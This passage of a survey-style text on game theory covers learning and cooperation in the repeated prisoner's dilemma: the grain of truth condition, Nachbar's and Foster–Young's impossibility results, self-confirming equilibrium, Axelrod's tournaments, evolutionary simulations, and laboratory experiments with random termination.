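The theorem does not guarantee a good equilibrium. Both of Carla and Dan's games satisfy its conditions and end in mutual defection. It also does not guarantee that play will settle on a single equilibrium, because players may move between several, as Levy (2015) stresses in *Limits to Rational Learning*.

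Levy also showed that play need not come close to an exact equilibrium, only to an approximate one, which settled a question Kalai and Lehrer had left open. In his six-player example, four players randomise at about 50:50 in certain rare rounds and hold a tiny mistaken doubt about a fifth player. A doubt of size e³ shifts their play away from 50:50 by e, a much larger amount. If e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n counts these rounds, the doubts add up to a finite total and the grain of truth holds. But the shifts remain large enough that someone who saw the whole infinite record could distinguish the play from that of any exact equilibrium. Over any fixed number of rounds the difference disappears, so it matters little in practice. Levy notes that the example relies on very special payoffs and leaves open whether a two-player example exists.

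### The conflict between predicting and optimising

The grain of truth condition requires a player to give the partner's actual strategy some positive probability, and one chance in a billion is enough. A player could easily meet it by giving some weight to every strategy, but there are too many strategies to do so. Nachbar shows this with a short argument. For any rule that predicts a partner's next move, there is a strategy that plays Right for certain whenever the rule gives Left more than half the probability, and Left for certain otherwise. Against this strategy, the rule is always wrong by at least one half.

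Players must therefore concentrate on some smaller set of strategies, which may or may not contain their own best replies. In the example with Grim and Always Defect, it does. Nachbar asks whether we can expect this of players who are merely cautious and have not already coordinated in some way. He requires the set to be neutral, which means, among other things, that it doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats the two players alike, and includes trivial variants of its members, such as the same strategy with the two moves swapped.

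Matching pennies illustrates the trouble. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Each thinks the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss the coin every round. Anna's best reply is to copy Ben's round 1 choice in every later round, and Ben's is to keep playing the opposite of Anna's round 1 choice, but neither strategy is among the three they considered.

Suppose both open with heads. From round 2 on, Anna always plays heads and Ben always plays tails, so she loses every time. Of her three hypotheses, only the one that Ben is tossing his coin fits Ben's heads followed by tails. Every move would then be equally good for her, so she keeps playing heads and attributes her losses to bad luck. Enlarging the set to include strategies that react to the first round makes the best replies more complicated too, and they fall outside the larger set.

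Nachbar proved that, for every neutral set of strategies, either some player's best reply lies outside the set or the players cannot learn to predict all the strategies in it. This holds in games where neither player has a weakly dominant move (one that is never worse than any other, whatever the opponent does), if the players are impatient enough. In matching pennies and many other games, it holds however patient they are. Caution alone therefore can't guarantee that players will learn to predict each other, though they may still do so.

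It has a consequence in the game of chicken. In Nachbar's version, two players who make the same move get 0 or 1 each, while if they make different moves, one gets 9 and the other 10. It seems reasonable for Anna to think that if a strategy is best for her, Ben may have chosen it too. But if her strategy doesn't randomise and she can learn to predict Ben when he uses the same one, she will come to expect their moves to match in every round, and then she would do better to play differently. So a strategy that doesn't randomise is never a best reply to beliefs that let her learn to predict an opponent who uses that same strategy.

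The theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant in the stage game. The game's best-known solutions still involve the kind of prior agreement Nachbar has in mind. The set of Grim and Always Defect is not neutral, because a neutral set that includes Always Defect must also include Always Cooperate. Anna and Ben already agree on which few strategies are worth considering before they learn anything about each other.

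### Opponents whose payoffs are uncertain

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe games in which no way of learning, Bayesian or not, avoids the conflict.

Their example is matching pennies with prizes instead of money. If both coins show heads, Ben buys Anna an ice cream, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If the coins differ, she buys him a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

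Suppose both players can predict each other well. If Anna is certain to play heads, Ben will foresee this and play tails, but Anna will foresee that too and not play heads after all. The same is true of any move that either player is certain to make, so both must be randomising. A rational player randomises only if the two moves are worth exactly the same to them. Ben's forecast of Anna depends only on his initial beliefs and the moves so far, so in any round there are finitely many forecasts he could hold. How much he likes each of the four prizes, however, could take any value in a range, so the chance that his preferences make the two moves exactly equal under one of those forecasts is zero.

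This version of the argument, which James Jordan used earlier, assumes that players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players of any patience, who could try conditional strategies and look for long patterns. They start from a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their moves. Before play begins, they add a small random amount to each payoff once and tell each player only his own payoffs. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium. This holds whatever the players initially believe and whatever learning rule they use.

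Play can still approach an equilibrium on average. Under fictitious play in matching pennies, for example, the frequencies of heads and tails approach those of the equilibrium, although neither player ever randomizes. An observer who only counted moves would think the players had learned the equilibrium.

Kalai and Lehrer had concluded that players who don't know each other's payoffs eventually behave as if they did. Both results are correct because they assume different kinds of uncertainty about payoffs. If a player's payoff table comes from a list of possible tables, each table has a positive probability, and so does the behaviour that goes with it. If the payoffs can take any value in a range, each exact value has probability zero, and the grain of truth condition fails.

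Foster and Young also extend the result to any finite game whose payoffs include normally distributed errors, though failure then has a positive probability instead of being certain. The extension covers the prisoner's dilemma, but only because large errors could turn its payoffs into something like those of matching pennies, which is very unlikely when the errors have a small variance. The result matters most where players have opposed interests and want to be unpredictable, which is not the main difficulty in a relationship built on reciprocity.

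### Relaxing the condition

The grain of truth is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Suppose Anna and Ben each believe the other is certain to quit some day, with a chance of 1/4 in round 1, 1/5 in round 2 if they have not already quit, 1/6 in round 3 and so on. The chance that the partner lasts through round k is then 3/(k + 3), which shrinks to zero. Since the chance of quitting in any round is always below one third, each goes on cooperating, just as two players who trusted each other completely would. Neither gave any probability to the other cooperating for ever, so both are permanently wrong about the distant future. But in round 97 each thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the other will quit, and at δ = 0.75 what happens more than 20 rounds ahead hardly affects their decisions.

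Kalai and Lehrer's condition is somewhat weaker than a grain of truth. It requires only that players give positive probability to any set of histories that actually has positive probability. Levy lists Alvaro Sandroni and Thomas Norman among those who later weakened it further. Levy also lists critics, including Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico, who argued that the condition holds only in exceptional cases or requires too much prior coordination.

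Other researchers kept the condition and looked for a large set of strategies that meets it. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the only previously known sets were small, such as ones for the prisoner's dilemma. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gave the first general answer, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues improved it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Their set contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out and the best replies to all reasonable beliefs about the set. In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs converge to approximate equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies that theorem to AI agents.

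The difficulty for such a set is the strategy that does the opposite of whatever someone predicts. Wyeth and colleagues deal with it by giving all players access to a reflective oracle, an idea that Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about which of its own two possible outputs is more likely, then produces the other. Any definite answer would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the two are exactly balanced, and if it gives each answer half the time, both outputs are equally likely and there is no contradiction. Players end up randomising in games such as matching pennies without intending to. Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule out such a set, because the set may not contain the version of a best reply that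 never randomises.

The construction proves that a broad set can contain a grain of truth, but nobody could play this way, because a program can only approach the oracle's answers, with no way to determine how close it has come. The players must also share the same oracle, which settles in advance how they will resolve their uncertainty about each other. Nachbar's worry that some coordination has to come before learning therefore still applies.

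### Where learning comes to rest

Two players can stop learning without reaching a Nash equilibrium. Carla and Dan, for example, never find out that the other would answer cooperation with cooperation. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) proposed a weaker concept for such cases. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to his beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play, but may be wrong about what would happen after a move that nobody makes. Since no player sees anything that contradicts his beliefs, nobody has a reason to change.

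Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, so self-confirming equilibrium cannot rule out any of the folk theorem's outcomes, and in the two-player prisoner's dilemma it does not add any. As in Kalai and Lehrer's second step, we can replace each player's actual response to a departure with the response the other player expects, which turns the strategies into a Nash equilibrium without changing the moves. So patient players who have finished learning can still end up with almost any feasible payoffs above 1 each, and their initial beliefs affect which ones they get. Only the explanation of a bad outcome changes, because in a self-confirming equilibrium Carla and Dan may each be missing a real chance to gain by acting differently, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium.

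With three players, learning can lead to outcomes that no Nash equilibrium produces. Suppose Anna and Ben share a well with Eva, who can tell that somebody has taken too much water but not who, and can punish only one of them. Anna and Ben will each take too much unless they think their chance of being punished is above one half. Anna is certain that Eva would punish her, and Ben is certain that Eva would punish him, so neither takes too much. Eva therefore never punishes anyone, and their beliefs are never tested. In a Nash equilibrium both would have to be right about Eva, which is impossible because she can't be more than 50 per cent likely to punish each of them.

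Fudenberg and Levine gave conditions meant to rule out such differences. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to one of their theorems and proves a corrected version under a stricter condition, which holds in games where everybody can see who departed from the expected moves.

Players may be able to correct some false beliefs by thinking about what the others want. In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) developed a narrower version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use information about their opponents' payoffs. This can't help Carla and Dan much, because permanent defection is a sensible plan for a selfish player who expects the other to defect permanently too.

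They could also experiment. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs about untried moves "superstitions", and players who experiment too little may never escape a bad equilibrium that depends on such beliefs. Carla would risk the fewest points by cooperating once, defecting in the next round, and seeing what Dan does in that second round. If he plays Always Defect, she loses one point. If he copies her, he cooperates in the second round. She then cooperates while he defects in reply, after which both cooperate, and she is about 4 points better off in total at δ = 0.75. The test is worth making only if she thinks he is at least 20 per cent likely to be a copier, and she thinks the chance is 10 per cent. At δ = 0.9 the threshold falls to 6 per cent, so she would try it.

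## Computer simulations of simple learners and evolving populations

The players in the learning theorems form beliefs about a partner's whole strategy and work out a best reply. Simpler players keep a strategy until they notice another with a higher payoff, or repeat whatever has given them high payoffs so far. Each change of strategy alters the payoffs that drive the next change, so exact results about such players are scarce and researchers mostly simulate them.

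### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known simulations began with a tournament of 14 programs, mostly from experts in game theory, which Axelrod (1980) reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated with probability one half. Players got 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, as in the running example, but a lone defector got 5 instead of 4. Tit-for-Tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, earned the highest average payoff.

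Axelrod's *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes a second tournament with 62 entrants, some of them readers of computer hobby magazines. They knew the results of the first tournament but not how long each match would last. Tit-for-Tat defects only after its partner has, so it can never outscore that partner in a match. It won again by earning good scores with many different partners.

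The rules gave each move a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, so the continuation probability δ was above 0.996. With Axelrod's payoffs, the belief threshold p* was about 0.2 per cent, so cooperation was worth trying against almost any field of opponents.

The winner also depended partly on luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-Tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, which came third in 1980, won 31 per cent. It behaves much like Tit-for-Tat, but it can break out of feuds, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems random or hostile.

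Tit-for-Tat's results depended more on the strategies it faced than on luck. Programs in the reruns cooperated 75 per cent of the time on average, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat. When Knight and colleagues put the old entries into a field of 272 strategies, Tit-for-Tat did not make the top 16. Most of the leaders were programs trained by computer to play the game, and they seemed to gain by exploiting weaker opponents. Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from the first tournament and concluded that Tit-for-Tat's success depends on the tournament's design, the payoffs and the definition of success. If the score were the number of matches won, for example, Tit-for-Tat would score zero.

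### When successful strategies spread

Axelrod then treated the second tournament as the first generation of a population. In each new generation, a strategy's share grew in proportion to its average payoff against the current mix. One successful entry, Harrington, exploited weaker programs. It spread at first, then declined as those programs died out, while Tit-for-Tat kept spreading.

Three strategies are enough to reproduce this pattern in the running example. Suppose a third of the players always cooperate, a third play Tit-for-Tat and a third always defect, with δ = 0.75.

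| Generation | Always Cooperate | Tit-for-Tat | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 26% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 18% | 59% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 80% | 2% |

Which strategy wins depends on the starting mix of players. If 60 per cent always cooperate, 10 per cent play Tit-for-Tat and 30 per cent always defect, the defectors take over. By the time they have eliminated the unconditional cooperators, too few Tit-for-Tat players remain to survive by cooperating with one another.

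With only Tit-for-Tat and Always Defect in the population, Tit-for-Tat spreads if it starts at more than one-sixth of the population and dies out if it starts at less. This threshold equals p* at δ = 0.75, because meeting a random member of the population is the same gamble as meeting a partner of unknown type. The starting mixes that lead to a given outcome form its basin of attraction, so p* is usually called the size of the basin of attraction of Always Defect. A folk theorem describes the possible equilibrium outcomes, while a simulation can show which starting mixes lead to each one and how long that takes.

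The best outcome need not have the largest basin of attraction. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, studied players who each follow a fixed sequence of moves and start again whenever their moves differ. Cooperation is stable only if it follows an opening spell of mutual defection, which lowers the payoff from starting again. In the running example, one round of mutual defection is enough for patient players. A player who then defects on a cooperator in round 2 gets 1, 4, 1, 4 and so on, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 per round from continued cooperation. Russell and colleagues found that sequences with longer opening spells than necessary had larger basins, so populations tended to settle on those.

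### Which strategies are in the pool

*Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1992) argues that cooperation did well in Axelrod's simulated population because some strategies were left out. With only the tournament's strategies available, the game had a continuum of cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium of pure defection. When players can use any strategy in a finite game, the equilibria produce only defection. Nachbar's own simulations kept the equilibria of this full game. Cooperation eventually died out, but the population could stay partly cooperative for long periods and appear to have settled there.

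A 100-round version of the running example suggests why cooperation can decline so slowly. In a population of Grim players, a mutant that plays Grim but defects in the last round earns 301 points while the others earn 300. If shares grow in proportion to payoffs, a mutant that starts at 1 per cent of the population needs nearly 1,400 generations to reach half. Then a strategy that defects in the last two rounds has the same small advantage, and so on. A simulation that stopped after 500 generations would show a cooperative population, and an observer might wrongly conclude that cooperation was stable.

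Nachbar's objection applies to every simulation of this kind, because the results hold only for the strategies and rules that the researcher puts in. One such rule is the penalty for complexity. Ho's automata cooperated unless larger machines were penalised, but they still cooperated when the penalty depended on how often a machine changed state. *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (Schlag, 1993) found that with a penalty per state, permanent defection is the only single strategy that is stable in a strong sense. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes principles for choosing the pool of strategies, and the first is that the pool should be unbiased and its members computationally equivalent. The three strategies in the table above don't meet that standard very well, because they include Tit-for-Tat but not the suspicious version,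 which opens with defection and is no harder to carry out.

### Mistakes

When two Tit-for-Tat players are taking turns defecting, the next mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. Another mistake can start the alternation again. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each cell of the payoff table, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2 per round. If mistakes are rarer, the average is the same but takes longer to reach.

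When one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects by mistake, the pair returns to cooperation after two rounds. Over those two rounds, the player who slipped earns 5 points and the partner earns 1, whereas each would have earned 6 without the mistake. If each player slips once in a hundred moves, they still average about 2.94 points each per round.

Is it worth defecting on purpose against such a partner? Suppose Ben plays win-stay, lose-shift. If Anna defects once and then follows the same rule, she earns 4, then 1 while both defect, then 3 again for good. If she cooperates instead, she earns 3 in each of those two rounds. Cooperating is at least as good when

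3 + 3δ ≥ 4 + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

A player who always defects against win-stay, lose-shift gets 4, 1, 4, 1 and so on, which leads to the same condition. Grim needs only δ ≥ 1/3 because its punishment never ends. But when two win-stay, lose-shift players are both due to defect, neither wants to deviate, and afterwards both want to return to cooperation. They are therefore in subgame-perfect equilibrium, which two Tit-for-Tat players almost never are.

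In the rescaled payoffs, the condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium is δ ≥ g. Axelrod's payoffs have g = 1, so no δ below 1 is high enough. A lone defection followed by mutual defection yields 5 + 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, but more of it comes earlier. Raising the payoff for a lone defection from 4 to 5 is enough to rule out the equilibrium.

The next table gives long-run average payoffs in the running example when mistakes are rare.

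| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | Tit-for-Tat | 2 | 2 |
| Tit-for-Tat | Always Cooperate | nearly 3 | nearly 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Win-stay, lose-shift | nearly 3 | nearly 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Always Cooperate | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Always Defect | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reports long simulations in which probabilistic strategies mutated and competed. Win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well because, as the table shows, its players recover from mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators. A win-stay, lose-shift player who defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator earns 4 and so keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't build up in the population and attract defectors.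 However, win-stay, lose-shift does badly in a population of defectors, so another strategy may have to establish cooperation first.

Mistakes also changed the tournament results. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of intended moves, the original entries cooperated 65 per cent of the time instead of 75, and Borufsen's entry came tenth, ahead of Tit-for-Tat. The researchers note that the comparison is a little unfair, since many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected mistakes.

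### Mutants that nobody notices

Even without mistakes, a population of Tit-for-Tat players can become vulnerable to defectors. Players who always cooperate earn the same as Tit-for-Tat players in such a population, so they can become more common by chance. At δ = 0.75, a lone defector earns 7 from a Tit-for-Tat player and 16 from an unconditional cooperator, while everyone else earns 12. Once unconditional cooperators exceed five-ninths of the population, defectors do better than everyone else and spread. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, list this drift and the failure to correct mistakes as Tit-for-Tat's two weaknesses.

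A population of defectors has a similar weakness. Players who use the suspicious version of Tit-for-Tat also defect in every round there, so they too can multiply by chance. A mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner earns 9 from a suspicious Tit-for-Tat player and 2.25 from a defector, while the others earn about 4. The mutant can therefore invade once a little over a quarter of the population plays suspicious Tit-for-Tat.

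The same kind of argument works against any strategy, so no strategy is stable against every possible mutant. García and van Veelen's *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) connects this result with computer simulations. A simulated population that keeps receiving new strategies can therefore move in and out of cooperation indefinitely. The argument depends on mutants who behave exactly like everyone else. Occasional mistakes give some of these mutants a different payoff from everyone else, because they force players into situations where the strategies differ.

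### Learning from payoffs alone

A player can also learn without copying others. In the simplest models, Anna knows only her own moves and payoffs, and compares each payoff with an aspiration level, the payoff she considers good enough. If the payoff reaches that level, she repeats her move. If not, she may change it. Win-stay, lose-shift is the special case in which the aspiration level is fixed between 1 and 3 and she always changes her move when the payoff falls short.

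Suppose Anna and Ben each have an aspiration level of 2 and change their move half the time when they get less than that, without thinking about the other player. Mutual cooperation satisfies both, so once they reach it they stay. Mutual defection satisfies neither. If only Anna switches from defection, she gets 0 and Ben gets 4, so she eventually switches back. If both switch in the same round, they reach mutual cooperation. Starting from mutual defection, they take eight rounds on average to get there.

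But a player who gets used to earning 1 stops being disappointed by it, and then mutual defection lasts too. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998), Rajeeva Karandikar, Dilip Mookherjee, Debraj Ray and Fernando Vega-Redondo modelled players whose aspirations move gradually towards the payoffs they receive, apart from rare small shocks. They proved that players of a prisoner's dilemma cooperate most of the time in the long run if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough.

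A shock affects mutual defection and mutual cooperation differently. If a shock raises Anna's aspiration above 1 during mutual defection, she tries cooperating, and Ben's payoff of 4 raises his aspiration too. Both are then dissatisfied with 1 and can happen to cooperate at the same time. If a shock disrupts mutual cooperation, both players' aspirations are still near 3, and if these adjust slowly, the players remain dissatisfied until they find cooperation again.

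In *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002), Michael Macy and Andreas Flache analysed players who learn by a rule that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had developed in psychology. A player becomes more likely to repeat a move if its payoff is above the player's aspiration level, and less likely if it is below. The size of the change depends on how far the payoff is from that level.

Take an aspiration level of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5. With surprises scaled so that the largest equals 1, the running example gives these adjustments to Anna's probability of cooperating:

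| Anna, Ben | Anna's payoff | Effect on Anna's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | Rises by a quarter of its distance from 1 |
| C, D | 0 | Falls by half |
| D, C | 4 | Falls by half |
| D, D | 1 | Rises by a quarter of its distance from 1 |

Both players start with a 50 per cent chance of cooperating. A lone defection halves both players' probabilities of cooperating, while mutual defection raises them, so the two tend to hover in the middle. From this start, they have about a 3 per cent chance of cooperating together four times in a row. If they do, each is 84 per cent likely to cooperate in the next round, and there is a 27 per cent chance that neither will ever defect again. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation in a row, that chance is 80 per cent. Such runs will occur sooner or later, and eventually one never ends. Macy and Flache call this process stochastic collusion.

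This route to cooperation works only for a narrow range of aspiration levels. A player with an aspiration below 1 is satisfied with mutual defection, which can then lock in too, and a player with one above 3 is never satisfied with mutual cooperation. Macy and Flache found that aspirations that adapt to experience make cooperation harder to sustain, contrary to what one might expect from the 1998 theorem. The models treat satisfaction differently. In the theorem, a player repeats any move whose payoff meets the aspiration level, even barely. A Bush–Mosteller learner who has come to expect 3 gets almost no reinforcement from another 3, so little restores the habit of cooperating after an accident.

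### Populations of learners

Other simulated learners know how their partner's moves depend on their own and adjust their strategy to earn more. Suppose Ben cooperates 70 per cent of the time after Anna has cooperated and 20 per cent of the time after she has defected. The difference, 0.5, measures how strongly he reciprocates. When Anna cooperates instead of defecting, she loses 1 but raises Ben's chance of cooperating by 0.5. His cooperation is worth 3 to her, so she gains 1.5 on average. In general, a player earns more by cooperating more often if the difference exceeds what she loses by cooperating divided by what her partner gains, which is 1/3 here. If Ben's two probabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the difference exceeds 1/3 only two times in nine.

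Two selfish learners usually end up defecting against each other. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 pairs who started with random memory-one strategies in a game where the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost. At each step, a player considered a slightly altered strategy and adopted it if it earned more against the partner's current one. Only about 6 per cent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection.

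Results improved sharply when one of the two learners used a different rule. This player tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two are earning about the same, and to reduce the gap when they are not. Under mutual defection the payoffs are equal, so the player occasionally tries cooperating. Its concern for fairness keeps this cooperation conditional, and the selfish partner soon learns that cooperating earns it more. Both parts of the rule matter, because a learner that considers only the total ends up cooperating with a defector, and one that considers only fairness settles for equal but low payoffs.

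McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete. Selfish learning won if players judged a rule after fewer than about 20 steps. After about 60 steps, the other rule was better whatever the rest of the population did, and a few players using it could displace the selfish learners. Selfish learning can survive in some games where selfish learners reach efficient outcomes, such as one in which a player does best by acting differently from the other player.

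Selfish learners can also do better in a large population if they learn at different speeds. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 players who each played all the others and then moved their strategy in the direction that most increased their own payoff. The population ended in permanent defection when everyone learned at the same rate, but when the rates varied it ended in generous Tit-for-Tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection.

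Differences in learning rate matter early. At first too few players reciprocate strongly, so everyone becomes both less forgiving and less reciprocal. Fast learners reach near-total defection first. Against them, the quickest way to earn more is to stop forgiving, while changing how one responds to cooperation gains almost nothing. Slow learners who started out highly reciprocal therefore lose their forgiveness but keep their reciprocity. They make cooperation profitable for the rest, who then follow them. To check this, Wolfe and Plotkin gave all players the same low learning rate once forgiveness had collapsed, and the population still became cooperative. When they made the rates vary only from that point on, it did not.

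Forgiveness then grows until the probability of forgiving a defection reaches one minus the ratio of cost to benefit, or two-thirds in the running example. At that point, nobody gains by cooperating either more or less. The equilibrium is delicate. In 500 trials with random disturbances, populations with varied learning rates always returned to it, while populations with equal rates never did.

The mechanism needs a large population, and results were mixed in populations of ten. If cooperation brings too little benefit, no spread of learning rates helps. Wolfe and Plotkin also assume that players can calculate exactly which change would earn them more against everyone and that players respond only to their partner's last move.

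Players can instead draw on a longer record. In *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023), Patra, Sengupta and colleagues studied players who use Bayes' rule to infer how their partner behaves, then act on that estimate without calculating a best reply. Players who were somewhat less generous than they judged their partner to be outperformed more of the strategies that look back only one round. Players who were somewhat more generous did better when the benefits of cooperation were large relative to its cost.

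The rule by which players change their strategies can matter as much as the game. Wolfe and Plotkin contrast their learners with populations that cycle endlessly between cooperation and defection, in which Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Always Cooperate spread by imitation with rare mutations. To predict what people will do, a researcher has to watch them play and find out which rule they follow.

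## Laboratory games with no known last round

Experimenters can end a game at random so that nobody knows in advance which round is the last. After each round, a computer draws a random number or somebody rolls a die, and the game continues with a probability δ that all the players know. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method, called random termination, in 1978. Players usually earn the sum of their points from all rounds, so δ works like a discount factor if they care only about their expected earnings.

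Selten objected that subjects know the experiment can't still be running next year, so cooperation could in principle unravel from that distant end. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that someone still playing in the last second of the year would hardly rule out another round. Subjects also understand the random stopping rule fairly well. When Dal Bó asked them how long games would last on average, 71 per cent gave the exact answer for a continuation probability of δ = 0.5 and 56 per cent for δ = 0.75. But the probability they have in mind may still differ from the announced one, so comparisons between treatments are more trustworthy than exact thresholds.

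### Why the early results were weak

Roth and Murnighan's game had g = ℓ = 0.5, the same as the running example. Their 121 subjects cooperated in the first round 19 per cent of the time at δ = 0.105, 30 per cent at δ = 0.5 and 36 per cent at δ = 0.895. The rise is small given that, at the highest δ, Grim is worth playing even if the partner is only 6 per cent likely to play it too. In a second study in 1983, 252 subjects cooperated less at the highest δ than at the middle one.

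The design made it unlikely that repetition would increase cooperation. Each subject played only one repeated game at each δ, so subjects could learn little from experience. The opponent was an experimenter following Tit-for-Tat or Grim, and subjects did not know which. The experimenters also gave a prize to the best player instead of paying in proportion to points, which turned the game into a contest.

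Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, set out to correct these faults with 390 students in Los Angeles. They were paid in proportion to their points, and no two of them met in more than one repeated game. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether the game continued, with δ at 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths at those values of δ. If people cooperated more only because games were longer, they would cooperate equally in random-length and fixed-length games with the same average length.

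| Average number of rounds | First-round cooperation, random end | First-round cooperation, fixed length | Last-round cooperation, fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 7% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% | 11% |

In the fourth round, 35 per cent of subjects cooperated when a fifth was possible, but only 11 per cent did when they knew the fourth was the last. These figures leave out the first three games at each setting, when subjects were still learning.

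Dal Bó also compared two similar payoff tables. Both paid 100 to a lone defector and 10 to a lone cooperator. One paid 65 each for mutual cooperation and 35 each for mutual defection, while the other paid 75 and 45. The lowest δ at which Grim is an equilibrium is 0.54 in the first table and 0.45 in the second, so at δ = 0.5 only the second allows lasting cooperation. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first table and 19 per cent with the second. The theory correctly predicted which table would produce more cooperation, although cooperation was far from complete even with the second. A screen at the front of the room displayed a new random number every ten seconds to provide the public random draw used in the folk theorems, but the subjects seemed to ignore it.

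### Learning over many games

The UCLA students played at most ten games at each setting, but the 266 New York University students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment each played between 23 and 77 repeated games. Each student kept the same δ and payoffs throughout and was randomly matched with a new partner for each game. The stage games are those from the earlier comparison of the equilibrium and risk-dominance thresholds, with a reward of 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation. The table lists the six treatments from least to most favourable to cooperation, as measured by the belief threshold p*.

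| δ | Reward for mutual cooperation | p* | First-round cooperation, first game | First-round cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | Grim never pays | 34% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

Cooperation is only weakly related to p* in the first game, but over all games it follows p* closely, except that one pair of treatments is out of order. An experiment that stopped after one game, as Roth and Murnighan's did, would have missed most of this relationship.

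Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey confirms this with pooled data from 15 papers, covering 32 treatments, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They fitted a statistical model of first-round cooperation for each successive game, with g, ℓ and δ as predictors. For the running example's values, g = ℓ = 0.5, the model gives these rates:

| Game | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
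| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time whatever δ is. With experience, they learn to defect when δ is below the equilibrium threshold of 1/3 and to cooperate when δ is high. At δ = 0.5, where p* is exactly 1/2, the cooperation rate hardly changes. These rates are estimates from a model fitted to many different games. The last row is less certain than the others because only 1,030 of the subjects played a fifteenth game.

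Chance affected what subjects learned. Someone whose last partner opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of the next game, although the next partner was almost always a different person. If the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5, the likelihood rose by another 6 points. Two groups with the same payoffs can therefore end up with different levels of cooperation because of who met whom early on, as can simulated populations near the edge of a basin of attraction.

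### The equilibrium condition against p*

When cooperation can't be an equilibrium, subjects largely abandon it as they gain experience. In the pooled data, 34 per cent of subjects in such treatments opened with cooperation in the first game, and 14 per cent did in the seventh. When cooperation can be an equilibrium, the figures are 51 and 49 per cent. The folk theorem's condition is therefore a good guide to when cooperation will fail, but not to when it will succeed.

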